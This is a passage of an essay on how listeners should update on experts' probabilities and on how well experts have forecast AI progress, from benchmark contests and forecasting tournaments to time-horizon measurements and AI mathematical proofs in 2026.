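A listener can also treat the expert's stated probability as evidence. To apply Bayes' rule, they would need to know how likely the expert was to say "70%" if the claim were true and how likely if it were false. Hardly anybody has such numbers ready for every expert they might meet. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, offer a shortcut that they call Upco. If the listener's probability is p and the other person's is q,

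new probability = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

This amounts to multiplying the two people's odds. If both are at 70%, the combined odds are 7/3 × 7/3, or 49 to 9, which is a probability of 84%. Easwaran and colleagues call this effect synergy. Averaging the two opinions would give 70%, since an average can't be more extreme than both of the numbers averaged.

Pettigrew and Weisberg illustrate the advantage with a coin whose bias you and a friend initially know nothing about. Each of you tosses it 20 times in private. You get 5 heads and your friend gets 15. Averaging your opinions gives a curve with two humps, as if the coin probably favoured either heads or tails strongly. Multiplying them gives a single hump around a fair coin, which is exactly what 20 heads in 40 tosses supports.

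Upco gives the right answer when a report of 70% is 7/3 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This condition holds for someone who started at 50% and reached 70% on evidence independent of the listener's. It fails when two people both started at 70% and have learned nothing since, because neither gives the other a reason to change their estimate.

A listener who ignores where the experts started can even update in the wrong direction. Suppose a listener and two experts all started at 5% on fast progress, and each expert moved to 20% because of separate evidence. Applying both changes in odds to the listener's 5% gives 54%. Multiplying the listener's odds by the experts' present odds instead gives about 0.3%, as if the experts had brought evidence against the claim. If both experts had moved because of the same proof, the listener should stop at 20%, because 54% would count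 the proof twice.

Averaging has a different problem when there are two experts. A listener might adopt either expert's opinion on hearing it alone, and average the opinions if they differ. Pettigrew and Weisberg cite a proof by Philip Dawid and colleagues that this policy is consistent only if the listener is certain that the experts will never differ. Upco, corrected for a shared starting point, avoids this result. *Jeffrey Pooling*, a separate paper by Pettigrew and Weisberg, shows that it is also the only standard rule under which the order of consulting people makes no difference, provided the new opinion then spreads to the listener's other beliefs in the way the next part describes. But Easwaran and colleagues recommend Upco only as a rule of thumb. Someone who knows how likely each report was should use Bayes' rule directly.

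### What happens to the listener's other beliefs?

A listener who adopts a new probability for fast progress also has to revise whatever depended on the old one. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, proposes a procedure meant for real people, such as policymakers who take advice from scientists. The usual Bayesian account requires the listener to have a probability in advance for every report that any expert might make, including reports about things the listener has never heard of. Roussos leaves the report out of the calculation. It simply fixes the listener's new probability for the claim, and the other beliefs then adjust by a rule due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey:

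new P(B) = P(B | A) × new P(A) + P(B | not A) × new P(not A)

For example, a student choosing a degree might think there is a 60% chance that AI will do most routine proofs by graduation if progress is fast, and a 10% chance if it is slow. If the student puts the chance of fast progress at 30%, the overall chance is 25%. Copying the expert's 20% for fast progress lowers the overall chance to 20%, while copying the expert's change raises it to about 44%. The rule is correct only if the expert's report gives the student no reason to change the 60% and the 10%.

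Roussos's procedure can also handle some expert reports other than the probability of a single claim. In one example, Eva has a 4% lifetime risk of ovarian cancer because of her family history. A doctor tells her that the risk is about 23% for people with a certain mutation, which one person in a thousand has. Eva should adopt 23% as her risk if she has the mutation, keep her one-in-a-thousand probability of having it, and recalculate her overall risk, which rises only from 4% to 4.02%.

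The specialist in the earlier proof example gave a report of this kind by estimating the chance of a proof if progress was slow. The listener could therefore learn from the specialist how difficult the theorem was without adopting the specialist's opinion about AI.

Roussos also considers claims that the listener has never thought about. Suppose you give rain and sunshine 50% each, and a forecast then puts the chance of a hurricane at 30%. If rain and sunshine keep their relative weights, each falls to 35%. An expert astonished by an AI's capability may, like Knuth, never have considered that capability before either. In that case the listener can copy only the expert's current opinion, because the expert had no earlier opinion to change.

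Roussos accepts that the approach cannot settle disagreements between experts. A listener who defers to one expert and then to another ends up agreeing with whoever spoke last.

### Should the listener's own reasons count at all?

A listener who follows Reflection gives their earlier opinion no weight once they know the expert's. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a similar position about belief in general. She argues that if you recognize somebody as an authority on a question, the fact that they believe something replaces your own reasons for and against it, rather than being added to them. Philosophers call this preemption. The idea comes from Joseph Raz's theory of practical authority, in which an authority's directive replaces a person's own reasons for and against an action.

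The main argument for preemption is that if an authority is right more often than you are, you will do better by always following them than by weighing their view against your own reasons and sometimes overruling them (Ward, 2016, *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*). Suppose an expert answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, you answer 70% correctly, and your mistakes are unrelated to the expert's. You will disagree on 34 questions in every hundred, and the expert will be right about 27 of them. Unless you can recognize the other 7, you will usually be wrong when you overrule the expert.

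Jennifer Lackey and Christoph Jäger reject preemption. Lackey argues that an expert's testimony is one piece of evidence, perhaps a very strong one, which the listener should weigh with everything else they know. Jäger argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) that preemption goes wrong when the listener and the authority already agree or lean the same way. In the polling example, if your polls put you at 70% and an expert with entirely different polls is at 80%, then under preemption you would discard your polls and adopt 80%, even though the combined data support a higher figure.

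Ward also objects that the track-record argument treats the listener as choosing between the expert's answer and their own, when belief comes in degrees. A listener who weighs the evidence can accept that the expert's answer is probably right while being less sure of it than the expert is. In the example of the overconfident specialist, the specialist's probabilities were better than the listener's, as the track-record argument requires, but the listener did better still by learning those probabilities and correcting them for overconfidence.

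Listeners can be misled when they adopt an expert's confidence along with the expert's opinion. Ward describes the English case of *R v Dallagher*, in which a witness who professed expertise in ear prints said he was "absolutely convinced" that the defendant's ear had left a mark on a murder victim's window. The judge told the jury they could convict on this evidence alone if they were sure it was correct. The Court of Appeal later ordered a retrial, and prosecutors dropped the charges after tests showed that DNA in the mark was not Dallagher's. At the time, nobody had tested ear-print identification well enough to justify the witness's confidence.

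Forensic scientists often give evidence in a safer form. For example, a footwear expert may say that a print at the scene gives "strong support" to the claim that the defendant's shoe made it. Ward points out that this invites the jury to defer to the expert about the strength of that evidence, while still weighing it against the rest of the case. In Bayesian terms, the jury copies the expert's Bayes factor and keeps its own prior. A mathematician gives the same kind of evidence by saying how unlikely a proof was if AI progress is slow.

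Defenders of preemption have a good answer in some cases. Constantin and Grundmann argue in *Epistemic Authority* that an authority's belief typically gives a layperson reason to think the authority has already evaluated the layperson's own evidence, and has done it better. If so, the layperson would gain nothing by adding that evidence again, and copying the conclusion is right. But a listener needs grounds for thinking the expert knows about the listener's evidence. A specialist in algorithms may never have seen the evidence about AI in medicine or law that led a particular listener to 30%.

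### What if the expert says something absurd?

The two views seem to differ most when an expert says something that sounds absurd. A standard example is a previously sensible doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. If the doctor's word replaces the patient's own reasons, the patient seems to have no grounds to object.

The case is easy on Lackey's and Jäger's view. Suppose the patient thinks 4,000 pills has a one-in-a-million chance of being the right dose. The doctor would certainly prescribe it if it were right, but might also say it by a slip of the tongue in one consultation out of 10,000 if it were wrong. Hearing the instruction then multiplies the patient's odds that the dose is right by 10,000, which raises the chance to only about 1%.

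In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann argues that preemption can handle such cases too. He says a layperson may not reject an expert's judgement merely because it sounds outrageous, since some outrageous judgements are true. But a layperson can still use reasons from outside the expert's field to decide whether the speaker is acting as an authority. The patient told to take 4,000 pills a day needs no medical knowledge to see that this means one every 22 seconds, day and night.

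Dishonest experts are harder for preemption to deal with, as Lackey objects in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*. An expert who uses their standing to exploit people may say false things that aren't obviously absurd. The victim's own sense that something is wrong may be the only warning they get, and it is a mistake to require them to ignore it.

Claims about AI differ from the pills example because most listeners can't check them with simple arithmetic. A mathematician who predicted in 2021 that AI would prove a famous hypothesis by the end of 2026 would have sounded absurd to many people, and would have been right. A listener's sense of what is absurd often comes from using older systems, so it may be a poor guide. Listeners can still ask whether the expert misspoke, whether anybody has checked the result, and whether the claim lies within the expert's own subject. Their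 disbelief should count only as far as it has distinguished true claims from false ones before. If an expert's claims have turned out true just as often when they sounded absurd as when they did not, the Bayes factor for sounding absurd is 1. A listener who weighs all the evidence will then believe the expert as readily as one who defers.

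## How well have experts forecast AI progress?

Anyone who adopts an expert's conclusion is trusting the expert's judgement, so experts' track record matters. Nobody has a track record yet on the biggest question, which is when AI will match people at most kinds of work. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to judge calibration. Language models drafted this review under the direction of researchers at RAND. Experts do have a short track record on narrower questions, such as what the best score on a given test will be by a given date.

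### Contests and surveys from 2021 to 2023

Jacob Steinhardt's surprise over MATH came from a forecasting contest his research group set up. In August 2021 the group invited forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores AI models would reach on four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, with $5,000 in prize money for each. For June 2022 the forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, and the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1%, and the best model scored 67.5%. Both results fell outside the range they had given a 90% probability. Their forecasts were close on a video-recognition test and slightly too high on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately misleading pictures.

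The MATH forecast looked worse than it was because of unlucky timing. The 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed, and the previous best score was about 7%. If it had come out a day later, the forecasters would have seemed to overestimate progress.

Steinhardt's impression in 2022 was that AI researchers had expected even less progress than the contest's forecasters, but a year later he had a higher opinion of their forecasting. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared several sets of written forecasts for MATH and MMLU. He ranked his own and those of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, first, followed by those of AI specialists in a large tournament, superforecasters in the same tournament, and Hypermind. He suspected that effort explained much of the difference between his two assessments of researchers, since the first was based on hallway remarks and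 the second on written forecasts with a little money at stake. He acknowledged that two benchmarks are not many, but if he is right, an expert's casual remarks may be a poor guide to what they would have forecast with more effort.

Surveys reach many more researchers, but most of their questions are about events too far off to check. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers, collected in October 2023, gave this a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey in 2022 had put the date at 2060, only one year different from the 2016 result. The date then moved 13 years earlier in about fifteen months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

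The wording of the question made an even bigger difference. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents a list of years and asked how probable the milestone was by each. They gave the others a list of probabilities and asked for the years. The first group's answers put the 50% point 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. When the question was about all occupations instead of all tasks, the answer was 2116, which was 69 years later. Occupations are made up of tasks, so it is hard to see why machines that could do every task better than people would take that much longer to do every job. Grace and colleagues could not say what caused the gap. They noted that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that the question about occupations came after several questions about particular jobs.

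Both surveys used the same mixture of questions, so wording did not cause the 13-year shift. The shift was also much larger than the change in respondents' forecasts for particular tasks. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 it moved later. Most of those dates were already within ten years, so they had less room to move. Even so, anyone who quotes 2047 as what AI researchers believe should add that a different, equally reasonable question would have produced a very different year.

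### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most thorough test so far began in the summer of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 people forecast threats to humanity in four stages over several months. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate or nuclear weapons. The rest were superforecasters, generalists named for their high accuracy in earlier contests, mostly about geopolitics. The organizers rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate. Participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

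By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Four of them concerned AI's performance on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
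| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Olympiad result had a surprisal of about 3.5 bits for the domain experts and 5.4 bits for the superforecasters. Both groups erred in the same direction on all four questions, which is more informative than any single figure. But these errors were hardly independent, because language models improved faster than people expected, and that raised the scores on every test.

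The Olympiad question also makes the error look slightly larger than it was. Forecasters predicted the year in which AI would win gold, so the question could be settled by 2025 only if AI won early. If AI had still been failing, the question would still be open and wouldn't yet count in the sceptics' favour. The benchmark questions had fixed dates, so they don't have this problem. Without the Olympiad question, the averages are 30% for domain experts and 12% for superforecasters, so the pattern holds.

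Some of the experts' advantage came from news rather than better judgement. According to Steinhardt, superforecasters at the first stage gave a 95% probability that the best MATH score in 2024 would be no higher than 55%. Google's Minerva model had just reached 50%, which the superforecasters had failed to anticipate. The experts may have heard about it in time, in which case they were acting as what Ned Hall calls database experts. In an extreme case, one participant declined to forecast MMLU after learning the score of OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4 months before the public did.

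Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

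Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned rare events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

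On the AI tests, the experts were clearly less wrong than the other group. The overall scores are a poor reason to give the two groups equal weight on AI, because most of the questions were about other things. The success of the no-change rule is also a poor guide to AI. Under that rule, the forecast for the MATH score would have stayed at 50%, while the experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80%, and even that proved too low.

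The climate questions went the other way. Forecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper by 2024, and expected far more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air:

| Outcome in 2024 | Domain experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

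On both climate questions, the climate specialists were further from the truth than the superforecasters. They had expected more progress than the superforecasters did, as the AI specialists had in AI. One explanation is that people who work on a technology tend to be optimistic about it, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate technology. If so, the AI specialists' better scores are weaker evidence of insight than they seem. Two climate questions are too few to establish this, but they are a reason not to assume that a specialist who was right about the MATH benchmark would be right about a slower-moving part of AI.

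The organizers also divided participants into four groups by short-term accuracy, hoping to learn whose views on long-term risk to trust. They found no significant relationship between accuracy and the probability people gave to any of the long-term risks. More questions will resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

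### A panel that answers every month

The tournament measured opinions in 2022. To track how opinions change, the same institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the panel's 339 experts as the sort of people policymakers would consult. They include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For most quantities, panellists give a median, a 25th percentile and a 75th percentile, along with written reasons. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

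The early answers showed no systematic difference between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. But disagreement between individual experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. Experts mostly agreed with superforecasters, though they expected slightly more progress where the two groups differed. Both groups expected more progress than the public did, but most experts expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies did. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics.

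One of the panel's most quoted results was misinterpreted. Murphy and colleagues had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, and at first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid one. The question had actually asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best description of events. Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one expert is sure that the evidence will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will vote for "rapid". Another sees a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everybody votes for "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to. Both answer 23%, but the first sees no chance of "rapid" winning the vote.

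The Forecasting Research Institute reworded the result as an expected share of votes, and a comment under its *Introducing LEAP* credits a blogger called titotal with persuading it to do so. A co-author of the report defended the question because the organizers can use a vote in 2030 to score and reward forecasts. Critics also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious, since it had AI handling about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots making coffee. The co-author replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Panellists who disagree this much about what AI can already do can mean quite different things by the same forecast.

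Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* separately says that the institute's summary of the survey results it published in February 2026 made superforecasters sound more confident than they were that AI would soon beat them at forecasting. Good Judgment is the company behind the superforecasters, so it has an interest in whether AI beats them, but its complaint is another reason to prefer the panel's full figures to the headlines.

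Some forecasts from the panel have already failed. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert substantially underestimated progress. The jump looks smaller in light of a reader's comment under the post. The relevant set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved one each and three between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two problems to those that some model could already solve.

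### How long a task can AI finish?

The panel's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times people on a range of software tasks, then finds how long the tasks can get before a model's success rate falls to a chosen level. The 80% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The 50% horizon, which METR usually quotes, is longer.

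When the survey opened, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that more than seven months of the year remained.

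The experts seem to have extended an outdated trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December would mean doubling about every seven months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives nearly the same rate for 2019 to 2025, a little less than two doublings a year. If the horizon had instead doubled every four months, it would have reached about 6.4 hours by December. The trend line did well in the tournament, but forecasters who use one still have to choose which years to fit it to.

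For later years, the experts expected a sharp slowdown. The median expert gave an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. The medians come from different questions and may not describe any one person's view, but few of the experts can have expected the trend to continue.

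METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is from 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling every 3.6 months. If that figure is for 50% success, it can't be compared directly with the panel's forecasts, which are for 80%. But if the task length at 80% success has also doubled every 3.6 months since May, it passed eight hours in early October 2026, about four years before the end of 2030.

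Ajeya Cotra's own forecasts show how hard it is to correct such an error. In January 2026, when the best model's 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. In February METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. By early March Cotra, who now works at METR, thought the January forecast was far too low and guessed more than 100 hours. If the working week reported in November means about 40 hours at 50% success, the January forecast was too low, and the March guess may prove too high.

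The measurements have become much less certain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had solved most of the available tasks and only 19 of them were estimated to take people longer than eight hours. The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, and this accounts for some of the fast growth in earlier years. Above half an hour, difficulty rose much more regularly with task length, so the unevenness explains less of the continued fast growth in 2026.

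As with the Olympiad, people first notice the forecasts that turned out too low. A forecast for 2030 can prove too low as early as 2026, but it can't prove too high until 2030. It would therefore be wrong to judge the panel by its early failures alone. Forecasts for dates that have already passed are a fairer test.

### When AI did less than experts expected

In a METR trial in the first half of 2025, experts overestimated how much AI would help programmers. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools on. Beforehand, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%. Economics experts predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer.

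Even after doing the work, the programmers thought AI had saved them 20% of their time, when it had actually slowed them down. The machine learning specialists knew a great deal about the models, but the result depended more on how people work with code they know well, for instance how long they spend checking and fixing what AI produces. The trial was small and the setting unusual, and programmers who know a project less well may have more to gain.

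METR began a larger trial later in 2025, but many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted to use it. In February 2026, METR reported that programmers from the original group seemed to be taking 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because the missing tasks were likely to be those on which AI helped most. The experts of 2025 may have been early rather than simply wrong, though even the raw estimate for the original group is only about half the time saving they predicted.

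### A capability that had already arrived

Experts can also be wrong about the present. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity, along with superforecasters, about the risk that language models could help someone cause an epidemic. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving practical laboratory problems. Most expected that to happen only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and found that it already matched such a team.

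Here a mistake about capability led to a mistake about risk. By the experts' own figures, they should have put the risk nearer 1.5% than 0.3%, because the condition they thought was years away had already been met. A listener can make this correction without knowing any virology, as long as the expert has said what the risk depends on. Adopting the 1.5% outright would be too simple, though, because experts who learned that a model had passed the test so early, and that no epidemic had followed, might decide that the test was a less reliable sign of danger than they had thought.

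Forecasters who follow AI closely made a similar mistake. In the AI Digest's survey about 2025, respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk rating from medium to high, and it did. In their written reasons, many doubted that models could meaningfully help people without expertise. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* connects this with the biologists' underestimate.

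### Are capability, adoption and impact equally hard to forecast?

The same survey allows a direct comparison of forecasts about test scores, money and public opinion, because its 421 respondents made all of them for the end of 2025. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were not a cross-section of experts.

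| Quantity | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
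| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were much better than those of 2021 and 2022. They were nearly exact on FrontierMath, too high on SWE-Bench Verified and too low on the other two. News may again have helped, since some people answered after OpenAI's o3 had raised the best FrontierMath score to 24%. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher scores than the rest but were no more accurate.

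Their revenue forecast was the most striking failure. The survey gave an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct one, $6.4 billion, respondents who expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold. The respondents were unusually inclined to expect fast progress, yet they still underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. They erred in the other direction on public concern, expecting people to worry more about AI than they did.

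Revenue is only a rough measure of adoption, and better measures are often missing even for the present. Murphy and colleagues told their panel that AI currently assisted 2% of US working hours and asked what the share would be by 2030. The median answer was 18%. The researchers who produced the 2% figure later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%, which reduced the growth implied by the same 18% forecast from ninefold to little more than fourfold.

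Capability is easier to forecast partly because benchmarks give clear numbers at regular intervals, but benchmarks cover the kind of work that is easiest to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said this did not surprise him. An expert who was right about coding scores may therefore have no forecasting record on the tasks that matter most for some predictions about society.

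Nearly all the forecasts of AI's impact on society are still unresolved. In the panel's eighth survey, experts and superforecasters rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which credit cards are at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among those who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three-quarters of participants moved by no more than one point in either direction. The tenth survey, in June and July 2026, was about health and wealth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives a median forecast that tuberculosis, AIDS and malaria will kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. Nobody will be able to score these forecasts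 for a long time, and only the one for the scenario that happens can ever be checked.

Disagreement among forecasters is a rough guide to which questions are hard to forecast. In a small pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would become three times faster before 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%. When asked to suppose that AI could outdo people at month-long research projects, the two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%. They disagreed far more about extreme effects on society, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for every such event and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%, and supposing much faster AI progress did not close the gap. The tournament found no link between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk, so comparing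 how well each group forecast results on the MATH benchmark can't settle this disagreement.

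## What did the surprise at AI's mathematical proofs in 2026 show?

Between September and November 2026, AI systems proved several results that most forecasters had not expected until the 2030s or later. The proofs astonished many mathematicians, but someone who hears of their astonishment can't learn much from it without knowing why the success was unexpected. The system may be more capable, or the task easier for machines, than people thought. The forecasts may have been bad, and a better-informed person would have expected the success. It is also possible that the result is flawed.

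These explanations can all be true together, but once a surprising success has been announced, ruling out one makes the others more likely. Suppose a listener starts by giving each of the four a 20% chance, independently of the others, and thinks a surprising success will be announced if and only if at least one is true. The chance that none is true is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the chance of an announcement is 59%. After the announcement, the chance of each explanation rises from 20% to 34%. If somebody then checks the result and finds it sound, that rules out one explanation, and the chance of each of the other three rises to 41%.

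If the listener then learns that the task was unusually easy for machines, that explains the success, and the chance that the system is more capable than people thought falls back to its original 20%. If they learn that the task was not easy, the chance rises to 56%. The listener's opinion of AI should therefore depend on facts about the task, the forecasters and the checking as well as on the success.

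### Chess, Go and the Erdős problems

Chess is the best-known example of a task that turned out to be easier than people thought. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might prefer to talk about poetry. In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and in 1997 it beat him in a match. After the 1996 game Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't.

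He was largely right about Deep Blue, which searched up to 200 million positions a second and could do nothing but play chess. But anyone can respond to any success this way, and a person who always does will never notice that machines have become more capable. One test is whether the same method works on other problems. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, had learned from human games and from playing against itself. By the end of 2017 its successor AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself, had beaten the strongest programs at Go, chess and shogi. The method was not limited to Go, though all three games have exact rules and a clear winner.

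The timing of the surprise also matters. Nick Bostrom had written in 2014 that, at the current rate of improvement, Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade. But just before the match with Lee, two public forecasting sites gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning, so its win had a surprisal of only 0.6 bits. The bigger surprise had come in January, when DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui.

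A flawed result can cause as much excitement as a real one. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them, and Weil deleted his post. People who had become more confident in AI's mathematical ability because of the announcement should have given up most of that added confidence, but not all of it, because finding forgotten papers is also useful.

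Checking the proofs would not have exposed this mistake, because they were correct but not new. Seven months later, AI did settle an open question of Erdős's. As De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, it disproved a conjecture that had stood for 80 years.

### From Navier–Stokes to Riemann

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer to this question, which is one of its Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that such a flow can break down, along with a version in Lean.

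OpenAI had heard rumours a week earlier that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. According to its account, which Willison (2026) quotes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, it then set an unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other problems. The agents solved Navier–Stokes after about 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17. There were 10,000 agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026).

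The rumours make it harder to say how much the system achieved alone. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on the problem for almost a year, using AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, and had made a breakthrough in August. Buckmaster says OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt only after information about their work reached it. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their sessions with its tools, and got no answer. OpenAI denied all the allegations, Howlett reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Knowing that a famous problem is within reach helps a great deal, because most attempts on such problems fail. But both teams relied heavily on AI, so the dispute is mainly about credit and about what one system could do unaided.

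On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took roughly as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. The Navier–Stokes proof, by contrast, needed thousands of agents.

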